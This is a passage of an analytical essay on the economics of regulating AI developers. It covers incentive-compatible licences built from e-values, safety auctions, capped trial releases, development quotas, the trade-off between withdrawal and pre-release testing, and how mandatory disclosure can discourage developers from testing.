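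*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) explains this with drug trials. A trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it won't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company would gain $40 million on average. If useless drugs are 20 times as common as effective ones and all of them enter trials, about 56% of the approved drugs will be useless, even though the trial's error rates haven't changed.

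Bates and colleagues suggest a statistical contract to prevent this. The company first chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much profit the company may make for every possible trial result. The company then pays for the trial and receives the profit its licence allows. The regulator offers only licences from which a company with an ineffective product would earn, on average, no more than the trial costs. Such a licence is a rescaled e-value, a score that can't be negative and that averages at most 1 when the product is ineffective.

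This regulator doesn't need a prior. Bates and colleagues prove that a menu gives the regulator the best possible worst-case result if and only if every licence on it meets this condition. Suppose a licence were profitable for companies with ineffective products. Those companies would all apply, and some would win approval by luck, so the regulator would do badly if nearly all products were ineffective. When the condition holds, these companies don't apply, and the worst case is that no company does. This is a cautious standard, and a regulator with good evidence that most models are safe might reasonably prefer a looser one.

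They also checked whether simplified versions of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules meet the condition, assuming that final trials cost $50 million. Requiring two successful trials makes a placebo unprofitable even if approval is worth $10 billion, but not if it is worth $100 billion. Requiring only one success in two trials, which is looser than the FDA's usual practice, gives a placebo an expected profit of $444 million when approval is worth $10 billion.

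The AI example fails the same check. A developer that is certain its model is dangerous still has a 20% chance of passing. With a profit of 40, that chance is worth 8, and the test costs only 5. The regulator would have to charge an extra fee of at least 3 to deter the developer.

This is a serious problem for AI because a release can be worth far more than a test costs. If a release is worth $1 billion and the test misses one dangerous model in five, the total cost of taking part must be at least $200 million to deter a developer who knows its model is dangerous. That would also deter every developer whose safe model would earn less than about $222 million, since the test fails one safe model in ten. A regulator could avoid this by capping the revenue a licence allows, for example at five times the fee, but it would need the power to do so. Bates and colleagues note that the FDA doesn't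 cap prices or profits.

A developer might also repeat a test until the model passes. If a dangerous model has an independent 20% chance of passing each time, it has about a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, design contracts that stay unprofitable for bad products no matter when the company stops testing.

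One version of the contract pays out in stages, which would suit a gradual release. The evidence score starts at 1, and the chance that a bad product's score ever reaches some higher level is at most 1 divided by that level. Suppose the entry fee is $15 million. The regulator could let the developer earn $50 million when the score reaches 10, and another $1 billion when it reaches 100. A developer with a bad model would then expect at most $5 million from the first stage and $10 million from the second, which together only cover the fee. However, the contract assumes that the developer has no costs beyond the fee and can keep experimenting for free.

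### When perfect sorting is possible

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* applies these contracts to AI and studies which rules they can enforce. In its setup, a developer pays an entry fee and chooses a licence. The licence caps the price the developer may charge for its service, and the cap depends on how the AI model performs in testing. The regulator sees only the AI model's outputs.

The paper calls a menu of licences obedient if no developer that breaks the rule can expect to recover the fee, whichever licence it picks. A menu is feasible if every developer that meets the rule can expect a profit from at least one licence. If a menu has both properties, all the compliant developers enter and all the non-compliant ones stay out. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A ban on all AI models would be obedient, and a free licence for everyone would be feasible.

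Each model has an evidence distribution, which gives the probability of every result it could produce in testing. By the main theorem, perfect sorting is possible if and only if the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is a credal set, meaning that it is closed and convex. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so a model exactly at the limit fails. Convex means that any mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant.

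Suppose a rule requires a model to help with fewer than 10% of dangerous biology requests and fewer than 10% of dangerous hacking requests, and the regulator tests it with equal numbers of each. Model A helps with 15% of the biology requests and none of the hacking ones. Model B does the reverse. Both break the rule. But a developer that owns both can send each incoming request to A or B with equal probability, and this combined system will help with 7.5% of each kind, which meets the rule even though the developer hasn't improved either model.

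The licences can't admit a compliant system that is A half the time and B half the time without also letting at least one of A and B profit. If A and B would each recover at most the entry fee on average, so would the mixture. Any menu that keeps both of them out therefore keeps the mixture out too.

This is also the easier half of the proof. The developers that a menu keeps out always form a convex set, so a menu can match the rule exactly only if the rule's non-compliant set is convex. For the other half, the paper uses the standard theorem that a flat surface can separate a closed convex set from any point outside it. The surface between a compliant model and the non-compliant set defines a scoring rule that gives the compliant model a higher average score than any non-compliant one. The regulator can then rescale the scores into a licence worth exactly the fee to the developer of the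 best-scoring non-compliant model, and slightly more to the developer of the compliant one.

### What this means for checklists

Many proposed rules are checklists in which a model has to pass every test. The theorem implies that a regulator often can't enforce such a rule, even when it could enforce each test by itself, because the set of models that fail at least one test is usually not convex.

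To be cautious, a regulator can also treat every mixture of non-compliant models as non-compliant. In the example, the two rates must then add up to less than 10%. A model that helps with 4% of each kind of request still qualifies, but one that helps with 7% of each no longer does, even though it meets the original rule. The limit gets stricter as tests are added, and with ten such tests, a model with the same rate on all of them would have to stay below 1% on each.

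The alternative, which the theorem allows, is to replace the list with an average. The regulator could require the mean of the two rates to be below 7.5%, which A, B and their mixture all fail. But a model that helps with 14% of biology requests and no hacking requests would pass. If the regulator cares about biology for its own sake, it probably shouldn't accept this.

The theorem is also less restrictive than it seems, because it treats the evidence as a single draw from the distribution, and a regulator can usually put many questions to the same system. Suppose the regulator asks hacking requests in pairs. The system would help with both requests about 1.1% of the time if the developer tossed a coin once and submitted either A or B, but only about 0.6% of the time if the developer mixed A and B request by request. Single answers can't distinguish these two strategies, but pairs can. A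 licence that depends on pairs can therefore be worth more than the fee to a developer who submits the mixture, and less than the fee to one who submits A or B alone.

*Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) shows a similar difference between one observation and two. It designs contracts that also reward a company for honestly reporting how good its product is. For one broad class of products, two independent observations are enough to do this without wasting any of the reward the rules allow, but one is not.

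A checklist can work if the regulator tests a fixed system many times and estimates each rate separately, with more tests for models closer to the limit. The step-by-step licences in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* don't have this advantage, because they multiply the developer's gains one answer at a time and so treat mixtures of bad models as bad. Whichever method it uses, a regulator has to test the complete service, including whatever decides which model answers a request. It should also decide in advance whether to let developers comply by mixing models.

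### Experiments with licences

The paper includes three small experiments, none of which involves a language model or a dangerous capability. In the first, a rule prohibits three distributions over three outcomes, and a developer submits an equal mixture of them. A regulator that compares the evidence with each prohibited distribution separately grants a licence because the mixture looks different from all three, while a regulator that tests against all their mixtures does not grant one.

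The second experiment uses Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which 95% of the waterbirds used for training appear against water. An ordinarily trained model tends to rely on the background. The researchers compared such a model with one trained to do well on the group of pictures it handles worst, and set an entry fee of 15 and a maximum licence of 250. The regulator used 300 samples to set up the test. The licence for the second model then grew to the maximum, while the licence for the ordinary model never covered the fee. Nearly all of the difference came from hard pictures, such as waterbirds on land.

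This shows that the licences can work on real data, but the regulator knew roughly what a bad model would look like because it had built its definition of non-compliance from an ordinarily trained model. A regulator worried about an unfamiliar danger in a new AI model has no such example.

The third experiment, which simulates a fairness rule, is hard to interpret because the setup permits a gap of up to 0.6 between two groups, but the discussion of the results treats a gap of 0.5 as slightly too large.

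### Auctions

Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose making developers compete on safety. The regulator rejects every model below a minimum compliance score, pairs the rest at random, and gives the better model in each pair a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Bornstein and colleagues treat this as an all-pay auction, in which bidders lose their bids whether or not they win, because a developer can't get back what it has spent on safety. In their analysis, participating developers aim above the minimum in the hope of winning the bonus. The reported gains over simpler rules are 20% in compliance and 15% in participation.

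The auction deals mainly with effort, which an ordinary minimum standard doesn't reward beyond the pass mark. It does little about hidden information, because the developers' private information in this setup is how much they value the release and the bonus, not how dangerous their models are. The setup also assumes that spending more always makes a model more compliant, and that the developer and the regulator test with the same kind of data. With a single score, as with any average, a model can make up for a serious weakness with strengths elsewhere.

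### How far the assumptions hold

Most of these schemes assume that developers care only about average profit, but a cautious developer might behave differently. With a fine of 900, a developer with a 1% model gains only slightly on average by skipping the test, so a cautious one may well take the test to avoid a small chance of a very large loss. This wastes a test but lets nothing dangerous through. Bates and colleagues likewise show that their contracts still keep out cautious companies with bad products, though the contracts may discourage some with good ones. Companies that like to gamble are more worrying. A start-up that will close unless it has a successful release may pay an entry fee that it expects to lose, because it cares only about the small chance of passing.

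Limited liability makes gambling more attractive, since the company keeps all of the gains but bears only part of the losses. Entry fees help, and their main advantage over fines is that the company pays them before anything happens, so they don't depend on tracing harm or on what the company has left afterwards. But the fee has to come from the company's own money, because the company has less reason to stay out if investors or a bank will lose it instead.

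The contracts also assume that the evidence is genuine. Ramdas requires an experiment that the regulator can verify, and considers strategic manipulation of the data arguably impossible to handle. Even with genuine data, a poorly designed contract can reward false claims. If a contract pays more when the results better fit the company's claimed quality, using the standard statistical measure of fit, every company with a product that works at all does best by claiming the highest quality allowed. And if the company can state how noisy its data are, it can make a useless product profitable by understating the noise.

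The evidence must also bear on the danger the regulator cares about. The regulator would need about 30,000 trials without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that a model behaves disastrously in fewer than one in 10,000 uses. Buhl and colleagues give one in ten million as an example of a limit, and no feasible number of trials would be enough to show that a model meets it. A regulator would have to tie the licences to something it can measure, such as whether the model can plan an attack in a simulation. Developers would then stay out if they expected to fail the simulation, and these may not be the developers who expect a disaster.

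All these methods depend on developers knowing their model's risk. If a developer believes its model's risk is 1% when it is actually 25%, it will skip the test, accept the fine and pass an audit of its records.

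## Requiring tests when the developer does not know the risk either

The choice between a test and a fine sorts developers by what they believe their risk to be. With the fine of 100 from the earlier example, a developer skips the test whenever it believes its risk is below 12.5%, whatever its true risk.

Suppose 13% of models are dangerous and nobody can tell which. Half the developers are optimists who put their own risk at 1%, and the other half are pessimists who put it at 25%. The optimists skip the test and the pessimists take it, so the regulator sees exactly what it would see if the menu were working. But the untested models are as likely to be dangerous as the tested ones. The menu is worth about 10 per model to society, compared with 49.9 for testing every model. The menu could do even worse if some developers are confident because they never looked for problems.

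A higher fine doesn't solve this. A developer that believes its risk is 0.1% will skip the test unless the fine exceeds about 9,000, and one that believes there is no risk will skip it however large the fine is.

### Trial releases

The preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) works out what a regulator should do when neither it nor the developer knows the risk and the two honestly disagree about it. In the first of the analysis's two periods, the developer can release its algorithm to everyone or to a limited number of users. A larger trial is more likely to produce information about the harm, and everyone sees the result. In the second period, the algorithm either goes on general sale or comes off the market, and withdrawing it stops the harm.

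Each user gains u from the algorithm, minus any harm it does to that user (the internal risk). The algorithm also does external harm to all N households, whether they use it or not, and this harm grows with the number of users. The developer may suffer too, with χ equal to 1 if it suffers as much as one household and 0 if it doesn't suffer at all. When χ is 0 and there are no rules, the developer releases the algorithm to everyone who will pay for it.

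Let σ² be the external harm that the regulator expects one user to cause each household. (Guerreiro and colleagues call this uncertainty, because harm in their setup is the square of a quantity that averages zero, so more uncertainty means more expected harm.) The regulator should allow immediate release if

σ² ≤ (u − internal risk) / (N + χ).

Otherwise, the regulator should cap the number of users in the first period. After the trial, it applies the same rule to its updated estimate of the harm and either approves the algorithm for everyone or orders its withdrawal.

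The size of the trial depends on four more numbers. β is the weight of the second period, κ is the number of users that guarantees an informative result, and a trial with m users is informative with probability (m/κ)^α. G is the gain per user that the regulator expects from being able to act on the information. The best cap is

κ × (αΛN / κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ,

where Λ compares the future gain from information with the present loss from each trial user:

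Λ = [β / (1 − β)] × G / [(N + χ)σ² + internal risk − u].

Suppose there are 100 households, u is 1, there is no internal risk and χ is 0. The limit for immediate release is then 0.01. If the regulator expects a harm of 0.02, each user gains 1 but causes 2 in harm, so the regulator should order a trial. With β at 0.9, α at 0.5, κ at 50 and G at 0.1, Λ is 9 × 0.1 / 1 = 0.9. The cap is 50 × 0.9² = 40.5, so the trial covers about 41 of the 100 households.

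A G of 0.1 would fit a 10% chance of finding that the algorithm is practically harmless and a 90% chance of finding that it is too harmful to sell. In that case, the regulator allows a trial that will probably end in withdrawal, because the second period counts nine times as much as the first. If it counted only four times as much, the trial would shrink to 8 households. If each trial user caused a net loss of 2 instead of 1, the trial would shrink to about 10 households.

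### Why damages and taxes fall short

Economists often recommend making whoever harms others pay for the harm. If the developer had to pay for all the external harm after it happened, and agreed with the regulator about the risk, it would choose the right trial and the right release on its own. But if the developer expects an external harm of 0.005 instead of 0.02, it expects to pay 0.5 in damages per user. It can charge each user 1, so it releases the algorithm to everyone at once.

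The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate. This works in the second period, when a tax that takes all the revenue will stop any harmful release. But in the first period, the optimistic developer overvalues the information from the trial because it thinks the trial will probably go well. With a tax of 2 per user, a developer that puts G at 0.15 instead of 0.1 would want 50 trial users instead of 41.

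If the regulator knew what the developer believed, it could adjust the tax to correct for this. But pessimists would owe less than optimists under the corrected tax, so any developer would claim to be a pessimist if asked. With a single tax rate, the regulator can only make trials the right size on average, and the most optimistic developers will run the largest ones.

A cap on the number of users works without this knowledge. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that no developer is more pessimistic than the regulator, so every developer wants at least as large a trial as the regulator does and fills the cap. Their result covers only taxes proportional to the number of users. A tax that confiscated everything unless the developer chose the right number of users would also work, but would amount to a cap.

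Limited liability makes taxes less effective even when both sides agree about the risk. In the example, the tax of 2 per user is more than the price of 1. If the developer can pay only out of its revenue, the trial costs it nothing, so it has no reason to stop at 41 users. The cap still works because it doesn't depend on what the developer can pay.

### Whether the developer's belief should count

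The regulator in this analysis can ignore what the developer believes because the belief contains no evidence. Guerreiro and colleagues call the beliefs "dogmatic", meaning that each side starts with its own view and wouldn't change it on hearing the other's. If the regulator expects a harm of 0.02 and learns that the developer expects 0.005, it has learned that the developer is more optimistic, but it has learned nothing about the algorithm. Guerreiro and colleagues also judge the outcome by the regulator's estimate of the risk.

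Some disagreements about AI seem to be like this. Guerreiro and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have dismissed such concerns as overblown. All three have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and secret test results seem unlikely to explain their disagreement.

If the developer's belief rests on private data, however, that data can change whether the regulator should require a test. The test in the earlier sections is worth requiring when the regulator's prior is between about 2.1% and 31.5%. Suppose the prior is 13%, and the developer has already run a private test that catches 90% of dangerous models and flags 5% of safe ones. If the model passed, the probability that it is dangerous falls to about 1.5%. Assuming that the two tests make their mistakes independently, a regulator that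 saw this result should release the model without another test, because the probability is now below 2.1%.

If the regulator knows only that a developer is confident, it can't tell whether the confidence comes from data or from optimism. Suppose some confident developers have such a result and the rest are just optimistic, with models of average risk. The regulator should test all of them unless it thinks at least 96% have the result. It should therefore ask developers for their data and give little weight to their opinions.

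Guerreiro and colleagues accept that the best policy depends on what developers know. They think making developers pay for harm works well when developers know much more than the regulator and disagreement is limited, if courts can enforce it. They suggest this helps explain why the United States relies more on liability and the EU more on limits before release, but they offer no evidence that legislators on either side reasoned this way.

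### What a trial release cannot do

The trial in this analysis is a limited release to real users. Unlike a laboratory evaluation, it exposes the public to some of the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example. They also mention red-teaming, in which experts look for weaknesses, but leave it out to keep the analysis simple.

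A trial release also works only if the regulator can end it. If release is irreversible, information from the trial comes too late to be useful, and Guerreiro and colleagues' rule becomes a choice between allowing the release and forbidding it. A laboratory evaluation could still be valuable, and it may be the only kind of test that helps when a developer plans to publish its model's weights.

The assumption that harm rises in proportion to the number of users is reasonable for harms like misinformation, but much less so for catastrophic misuse, where a single user could do nearly all the damage. A trial could easily miss this danger. If the developer vets the participants, it will probably exclude the people most likely to misuse the model, so the trial will provide little evidence of what they would do with it.

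Guerreiro and colleagues also leave out the fixed costs of a trial. Without these costs, some trial is always worth running, because the first few users provide so much information. In the example, the best trial is worth about 4 more than refusal when the two periods are weighted properly. If the trial cost more than this to set up, the regulator should refuse the algorithm without trying it. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that with fixed costs, some algorithms would be neither tested nor released, and that developers and regulators would disagree about which ones.

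### When the developer may learn in private

So far, the developer and the regulator have learned from the same public trial. But a developer that doesn't know the risk at first may learn a great deal while working on its model, and the regulator may not know what the developer will learn or when. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule with the best worst-case outcome across all the ways the developer might learn.

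In their analysis, the developer and the regulator begin with the same belief about whether a technology is beneficial or harmful. The developer then raises the technology's level, which could represent how large its models are or how widely they are used. It can stop at any time but can't go back. If both hold the same belief, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, for example because it bears only part of the harm. The regulator sets the amount the developer must pay for stopping at each level.

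The best rule is a fixed fee for taking part and a hard quota on the level. In an invented example, the developer and the rest of society each gain 1 per unit of the level if the technology is beneficial. If it is harmful, the developer loses 0.1 times the square of the level and the rest of society loses 0.8 times the square. The table below shows the level at which each side would stop if it expected to learn nothing more.

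| Belief that the technology is beneficial | Developer would stop at | Regulator would stop at | Developer stops at, with the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 45 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 95% | 95 | 11.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 495 | 61.9 | 10 |

If both sides start at 90%, the quota is 10, because this level maximises the combined payoff of the developer and the rest of society. The fee is 8, which is all the developer would expect to gain if it learned nothing. Society gets 9 on average, the fee plus a gain of 1 from the technology. Without a rule, the developer would go to level 45 and society would lose 121.5 on average.

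Below the quota, the developer pays no fees for extra development, so it stops early only if it has had bad news. The regulator would want to stop then too, because the developer is keener to continue than the regulator is. Suppose the developer always learns at level 5 whether the technology is harmful. The developer then stops at 5 if the technology is harmful and continues to 10 if it isn't. This raises society's average payoff from 9 to 15, even though the regulator never sees what the developer learned.

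This is also why the rule has the best worst case. If the developer learns nothing, no rule can get society more than 9, and the fee and quota get exactly 9. Anything the developer learns can only improve the result.

The developer must stop at the quota even if the news is good. Koh and Sanguanmoo defend this by pointing to weak optimism, in which the news is good enough for the developer to want to continue but not good enough for the regulator to agree. In the example, when news raises the developer's belief from 90% to 95%, the developer wants to go to level 95, where society would lose about 271 on average, while the regulator would stop at about level 12.

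Weak optimism can develop without any positive evidence of safety. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that under many rules without a quota, the worst case is a developer waiting for bad news, where each step without a disaster makes it just confident enough to take another. This seems plausible for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, since people would see no accidents for a while even if the danger were real. It can still happen under a tax proportional to the level, and society's losses can then grow without limit. A tax that rises steeply enough prevents it, and a quota is the extreme version of such a tax.

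However, the quota also stops a developer with strong evidence of safety, even though both sides would want to go far beyond level 10 at a belief of 99%. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore let the quota change when the regulator itself learns something, but it should not change in response to the developer's unsupported claims. If the regulator's belief rose to 95% and it expected to learn nothing more, the quota would rise to about 21. If its belief fell to 80%, the quota would fall to about 4.

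Their regulator cannot inspect the developer's results, which makes the quota look better than it may be in practice. If a regulator could verify the results, it could use them to raise the quota for the developers that deserve it.

The rule also depends on the developer bearing some of the harm. If it bore none, bad news wouldn't make it stop, and its private information wouldn't help the regulator even below the quota. Because the analysis assumes both sides start with the same belief, it doesn't cover an overconfident developer that ignores bad news.

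### Approval, withdrawal and liability

A regulator doesn't have to learn everything before release. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) studies a product that a firm can test at its own expense before release and that everyone keeps learning about afterwards. The results are public, so the firm and the regulator are always equally informed.

The ideal policy has three thresholds for the probability that the product is good. In a hypothetical example, a regulator might approve a product once this probability reaches 95%, abandon testing if it falls to 60%, and withdraw an approved product if it falls to 80%. At 70%, an approved product would have to leave the market, but testing of an unapproved one can continue because a product in testing isn't harming the public. The threshold for approval is higher than the one for staying on the market because testing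 a little longer can prevent a bad release.

An unregulated firm would release its product immediately and never withdraw it. Making the firm liable for the full harm corrects this completely if the firm also receives all the benefits of a good product. If other people receive some of those benefits, full liability makes the firm too cautious. It gives up on testing too soon, releases too late and withdraws too readily. The best level of liability is then less than the full harm.

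Liability discourages testing more than the power to order withdrawal does. Even if both lead the firm to leave the market at the same point, liability also makes the firm pay for the time a bad product was on sale. The firm therefore expects to earn less from a release and abandons testing earlier.

Requiring approval gives the regulator control over the release, but the firm still decides how long to keep paying for tests. When the benefits to others are small, the firm tests for longer than is worthwhile, and Henry and colleagues recommend combining approval with some liability. When those benefits are large, they would abolish liability and relax the standards for approval and withdrawal, because a strict regulator would make the firm give up on products that deserved more testing.

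Henry and colleagues find roughly this pattern across industries. Ordinary consumer products face little approval regulation and a lot of liability, drugs face clinical trials and little liability, and aircraft are in between. The Boeing 737 MAX received its certificate 394 days after its first flight, under a system that let manufacturers approve much of their own work. They present this as an example of lenient approval combined with liability. But two 737 MAX aircraft later crashed, so it is also a reason not to assume that the existing level of leniency is right.

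The argument for leniency is probably weaker for AI models. It matters most when the cost of testing might make a firm abandon a good product, but a large AI developer's release can be worth far more than an evaluation costs. Henry and colleagues also assume that the two sides always agree about the evidence. An optimistic developer would underestimate its future liability here too, which is a reason to rely more on approval and withdrawal.

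### When withdrawal can replace testing

Withdrawing a product costs something, and harm may occur before anyone notices a problem. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, analyse an activity whose effects become known only after it begins. In their main case, a regulator should block the activity in advance only if its expected effect is negative and undoing it later would cost more than a certain amount.

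Suppose people will use a model for three years, and there is a 13% chance that it is dangerous. A safe model brings society 100 a year, while a dangerous one causes a loss of 900 a year. The regulator finds out which it is after one year. On average, the model loses 30 a year, so a regulator that could never withdraw it should block it. If withdrawal were free, allowing the release would be worth 144 on average, because a safe model would bring benefits for all three years and a dangerous one would cause harm for only one. Blocking becomes better if withdrawal costs more than about 1,108.

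A short product life strengthens the case for blocking the model. If people used it for only 15 months, the regulator should block it even if withdrawal were free, because people would have little time left to benefit from the model once it was known to be safe.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren compare reviewing an activity before it begins with reviewing it afterwards, but they don't include the option of a test beforehand. Adding the test from the earlier sections shows when withdrawal can replace testing. The table gives the prior above which the regulator should require the test instead of releasing the model and waiting. The last column assumes that each withdrawal costs 900.

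| When the regulator discovers the danger | Withdrawal is free | Withdrawal costs 900 |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| After about five weeks | 34% | 4.3% |

If the regulator could not withdraw the model, the figure would be 1.6%. The power to withdraw therefore makes a big difference only if the regulator can both discover the danger quickly and undo the release cheaply. A danger that appears within weeks still justifies early testing if customers have come to depend on the model and removing it would be expensive.

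The calculation also assumes the harm builds up steadily. If all the damage happens at once, stopping the release afterwards doesn't help. A developer that offers its model only through its own servers can switch it off in minutes but can't undo an attack the model has already helped with.

Firms can also raise the cost of a withdrawal. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the example of Facebook, which bought WhatsApp and then began integrating it with its own platform, making a later break-up more expensive. They show that a firm facing later review will make reversal costlier than is good for society. An AI developer could do the same by encouraging customers to build essential services on its model. That possibility strengthens the case for review before release.

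But the threat of withdrawal can also keep a firm from releasing a product that would benefit society on average, if the firm expects little profit when the product succeeds and a costly withdrawal when it fails. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that the regulator compensate the firm for withdrawals or, where that isn't possible, sometimes promise not to review the decision again. Such a promise would be hard to justify for a model whose worst outcomes are catastrophic.

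Even if neither the developer nor the regulator knows the risk before release, the developer can also gain private information afterwards if only it sees how people use its model. A regulator may still learn something from the firm's behaviour. For example, if a merger has made a company much more efficient, the company may charge unusually low prices to show the regulator that the merger benefited consumers. This works only if the firm profits more when its product is better for society. If harmful uses are also the most profitable, the developer with the worst model has the most to gain from looking safe.

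All of these analyses take the developer's initial ignorance as given. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus) lets the firm choose whether to investigate possible harms before release, which takes resources away from developing the product. The regulator can investigate only after release. When the expected harm is moderate, an efficient regulator allows products whose harm is unknown and fines firms for known harm, so investigating can only make the firm worse off. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products whose harm is unknown, but the fine for known harm takes all the profit, so the firm still gains nothing by investigating. A developer that truthfully tells the regulator it doesn't know its model's risk may therefore have had good reasons not to find out.

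## How testing duties change what developers learn and disclose

Whether a developer investigates its model's risk depends partly on how the law treats developers that find something bad. A rule that works well when developers' knowledge is fixed can therefore work badly when they can choose how much to learn.

### Why silence should give a developer away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that a regulator doesn't need to force informed companies to disclose anything.

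Suppose five developers have models with risks of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. Each knows its own risk, can prove it at no cost, and wants its model to look as safe as possible. If all five stay silent, outsiders assume that each model carries the average risk of 15%. The developers at 5% and 10% then disclose, because silence makes their models look riskier than they are. The remaining three average 20%, so the developer at 15% discloses too. That leaves two with an average of 22.5%, so the developer at 20% also discloses. Only the developer at 25% is still silent, and outsiders can infer its risk from its silence.

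Economists call this unravelling. It requires evidence that outsiders can check, since otherwise the developer at 25% would claim 5%. Disclosure must also be cheap. If the developer at 20% had to spend more on proving its risk than it gained by looking 2.5 points safer, it and the developer at 25% would both stay silent. Everyone must also know that the developers know their own risks.

This last condition is the doubtful one for AI. Suppose there are many developers of each kind, but only half have tested their models. The untested models carry an average risk of 15%. Developers that know their risk is 20% or 25% can stay silent and be mistaken for developers that haven't tested. Outsiders who reason correctly will estimate the risk of a silent developer's model at about 17%, so developers at 15% still disclose, but those at 20% and 25% don't. Even if 90% of developers had tested, those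 at 25% would stay silent, and outsiders would estimate their risk at about 21%.

Honest developers that haven't tested also suffer, because they look riskier than they are. They would like to prove that they have no hidden results, but a private auditor can't easily certify this. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, point out that a government is better equipped to check, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath.

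### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

Requiring developers to disclose whatever they know may discourage them from testing. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) finds that a seller will test and disclose the results if disclosure is voluntary, but may not if it is mandatory.

The analysis assumes that testing is free. If disclosure is voluntary, a silent seller can't plausibly claim ignorance, because it could have tested. Customers assume the worst, so the seller tests and discloses. If disclosure is mandatory, customers don't take silence as a sign of a bad result, because the seller would have had to publish one. The seller can then avoid finding and publishing bad results by not testing.

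The same thing can happen when tests cost money. In an invented example, a developer earns 40 from releasing a model that has a 5% chance of being dangerous. A private test costs 1 and is always accurate. Customers pay 2 more in total for a model with a published pass. The regulator blocks any model it knows is dangerous but can't order a test. It allows models with no reported results to be released, because enough of their developers haven't tested them.

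| | Free to stay silent | Must disclose what it knows | Must test and report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not test | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Tests | 40.9 | 38.9 | 38.9 |

A developer that is free to stay silent will test, because it has a 95% chance of earning 42 and can hide a bad result and still earn 40. A duty to disclose takes away the 40 it would earn after a bad result, which lowers its expected earnings from testing by 2. The developer then earns more on average by not testing, and it still complies fully with the law because it has no result to disclose.

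Under a duty to test, a developer can't release its model untested, so it tests the model, even though it would have earned slightly more by skipping the test.

A developer gains far less by not testing than society loses. With the benefit of 100 and the loss of 900 used in the earlier examples, an untested release is worth 50 to society and testing first is worth 94, so society loses 44 without the test, while the developer gains only 1.1.

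A duty to disclose also discourages testing most when developers think their model may be dangerous, which is when testing is most needed. A developer that privately suspects a 10% chance of danger gains 3.2 by not testing, while one that puts the chance below about 2.4% would test anyway.

Stricter enforcement doesn't help, because it leads the developer to stop testing instead of disclosing what it finds. If the regulator catches fewer than 45% of hidden results in time to stop the release, the developer does best to test and hide any bad results. Above 45%, it stops testing. If the regulator also fines the developer 200 for concealment, the developer stops testing once the regulator catches 7.5% of hidden results. The audits described earlier kept informed developers honest, but expecting an audit also gives a developer a reason not to run tests that would leave records.

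### Whether silence can be worth allowing

If a duty to disclose reduces testing, letting companies keep bad results to themselves might sometimes be better. Polinsky and Shavell model firms that each make a different product, don't know how harmful it is, and face different costs of finding out. They show that a test is worth more to a firm under voluntary disclosure, because a firm with a bad result can hide it, and a firm with no result earns less when customers suspect it of hiding a bad one.

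For example, suppose a product costs nothing to make, and a firm that charges p sells 10 − p − h units, where h is the harm its customers expect. The true harm is equally likely to be 0 or 4. If the firm must disclose what it learns, a test raises its expected profit from 16 to 17, so it will pay up to 1 for the test. If it may stay silent and half of all firms have tested, it will pay up to about 5.8. The test would be worth 2 to society if customers always learned the result and could buy the product at cost. In this example, firms test too little when they must disclose and too much when disclosure is voluntary.

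Voluntary disclosure can still be better overall because more firms test. Some find that their products are safer than average, and customers who would have stayed away can then buy with confidence. However, customers also buy some products that they would avoid if they knew the results. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either effect can be larger, but they couldn't find a simple condition for predicting which one will be.

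Earlier work is less favourable to letting parties withhold what they know. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that voluntary disclosure creates excessive incentives to acquire information and that sellers should have to disclose what they know. He sees a better case for letting buyers keep quiet, because they may otherwise not look for useful information. Schweizer (2017), in *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure*, shows that when the party acquiring information has all the bargaining power, it will in many situations invest more in information than is good for society.

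The case for letting AI developers keep test results secret depends on who suffers the harm. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, customers suffer it, so they reward a firm that can prove its product is safe. But a customer who uses a model to write software may care little about whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen. If customers in the table's example paid nothing extra for a published pass, the developer would earn 39 if it tested and 40 if it didn't, so allowing it to keep the result secret wouldn't lead it to test.

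Liability could also reduce the incentive to hide results. If firms had to pay for all the harm their products did, however careful they had been, customers would not need to worry about the risk. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure then lead to the same outcome. If customers could also reduce the harm by taking precautions, the firm would want them to know even the bad results. But if firms pay only when they have been careless, careful firms pay nothing and again have an incentive to hide results. Limited liability also weakens the rule that firms pay for all harm, because it can leave some of the harm unpaid.

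### How people read silence

Unravelling also requires people to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver then had to act on the information or the silence. The researchers also asked players what they believed.

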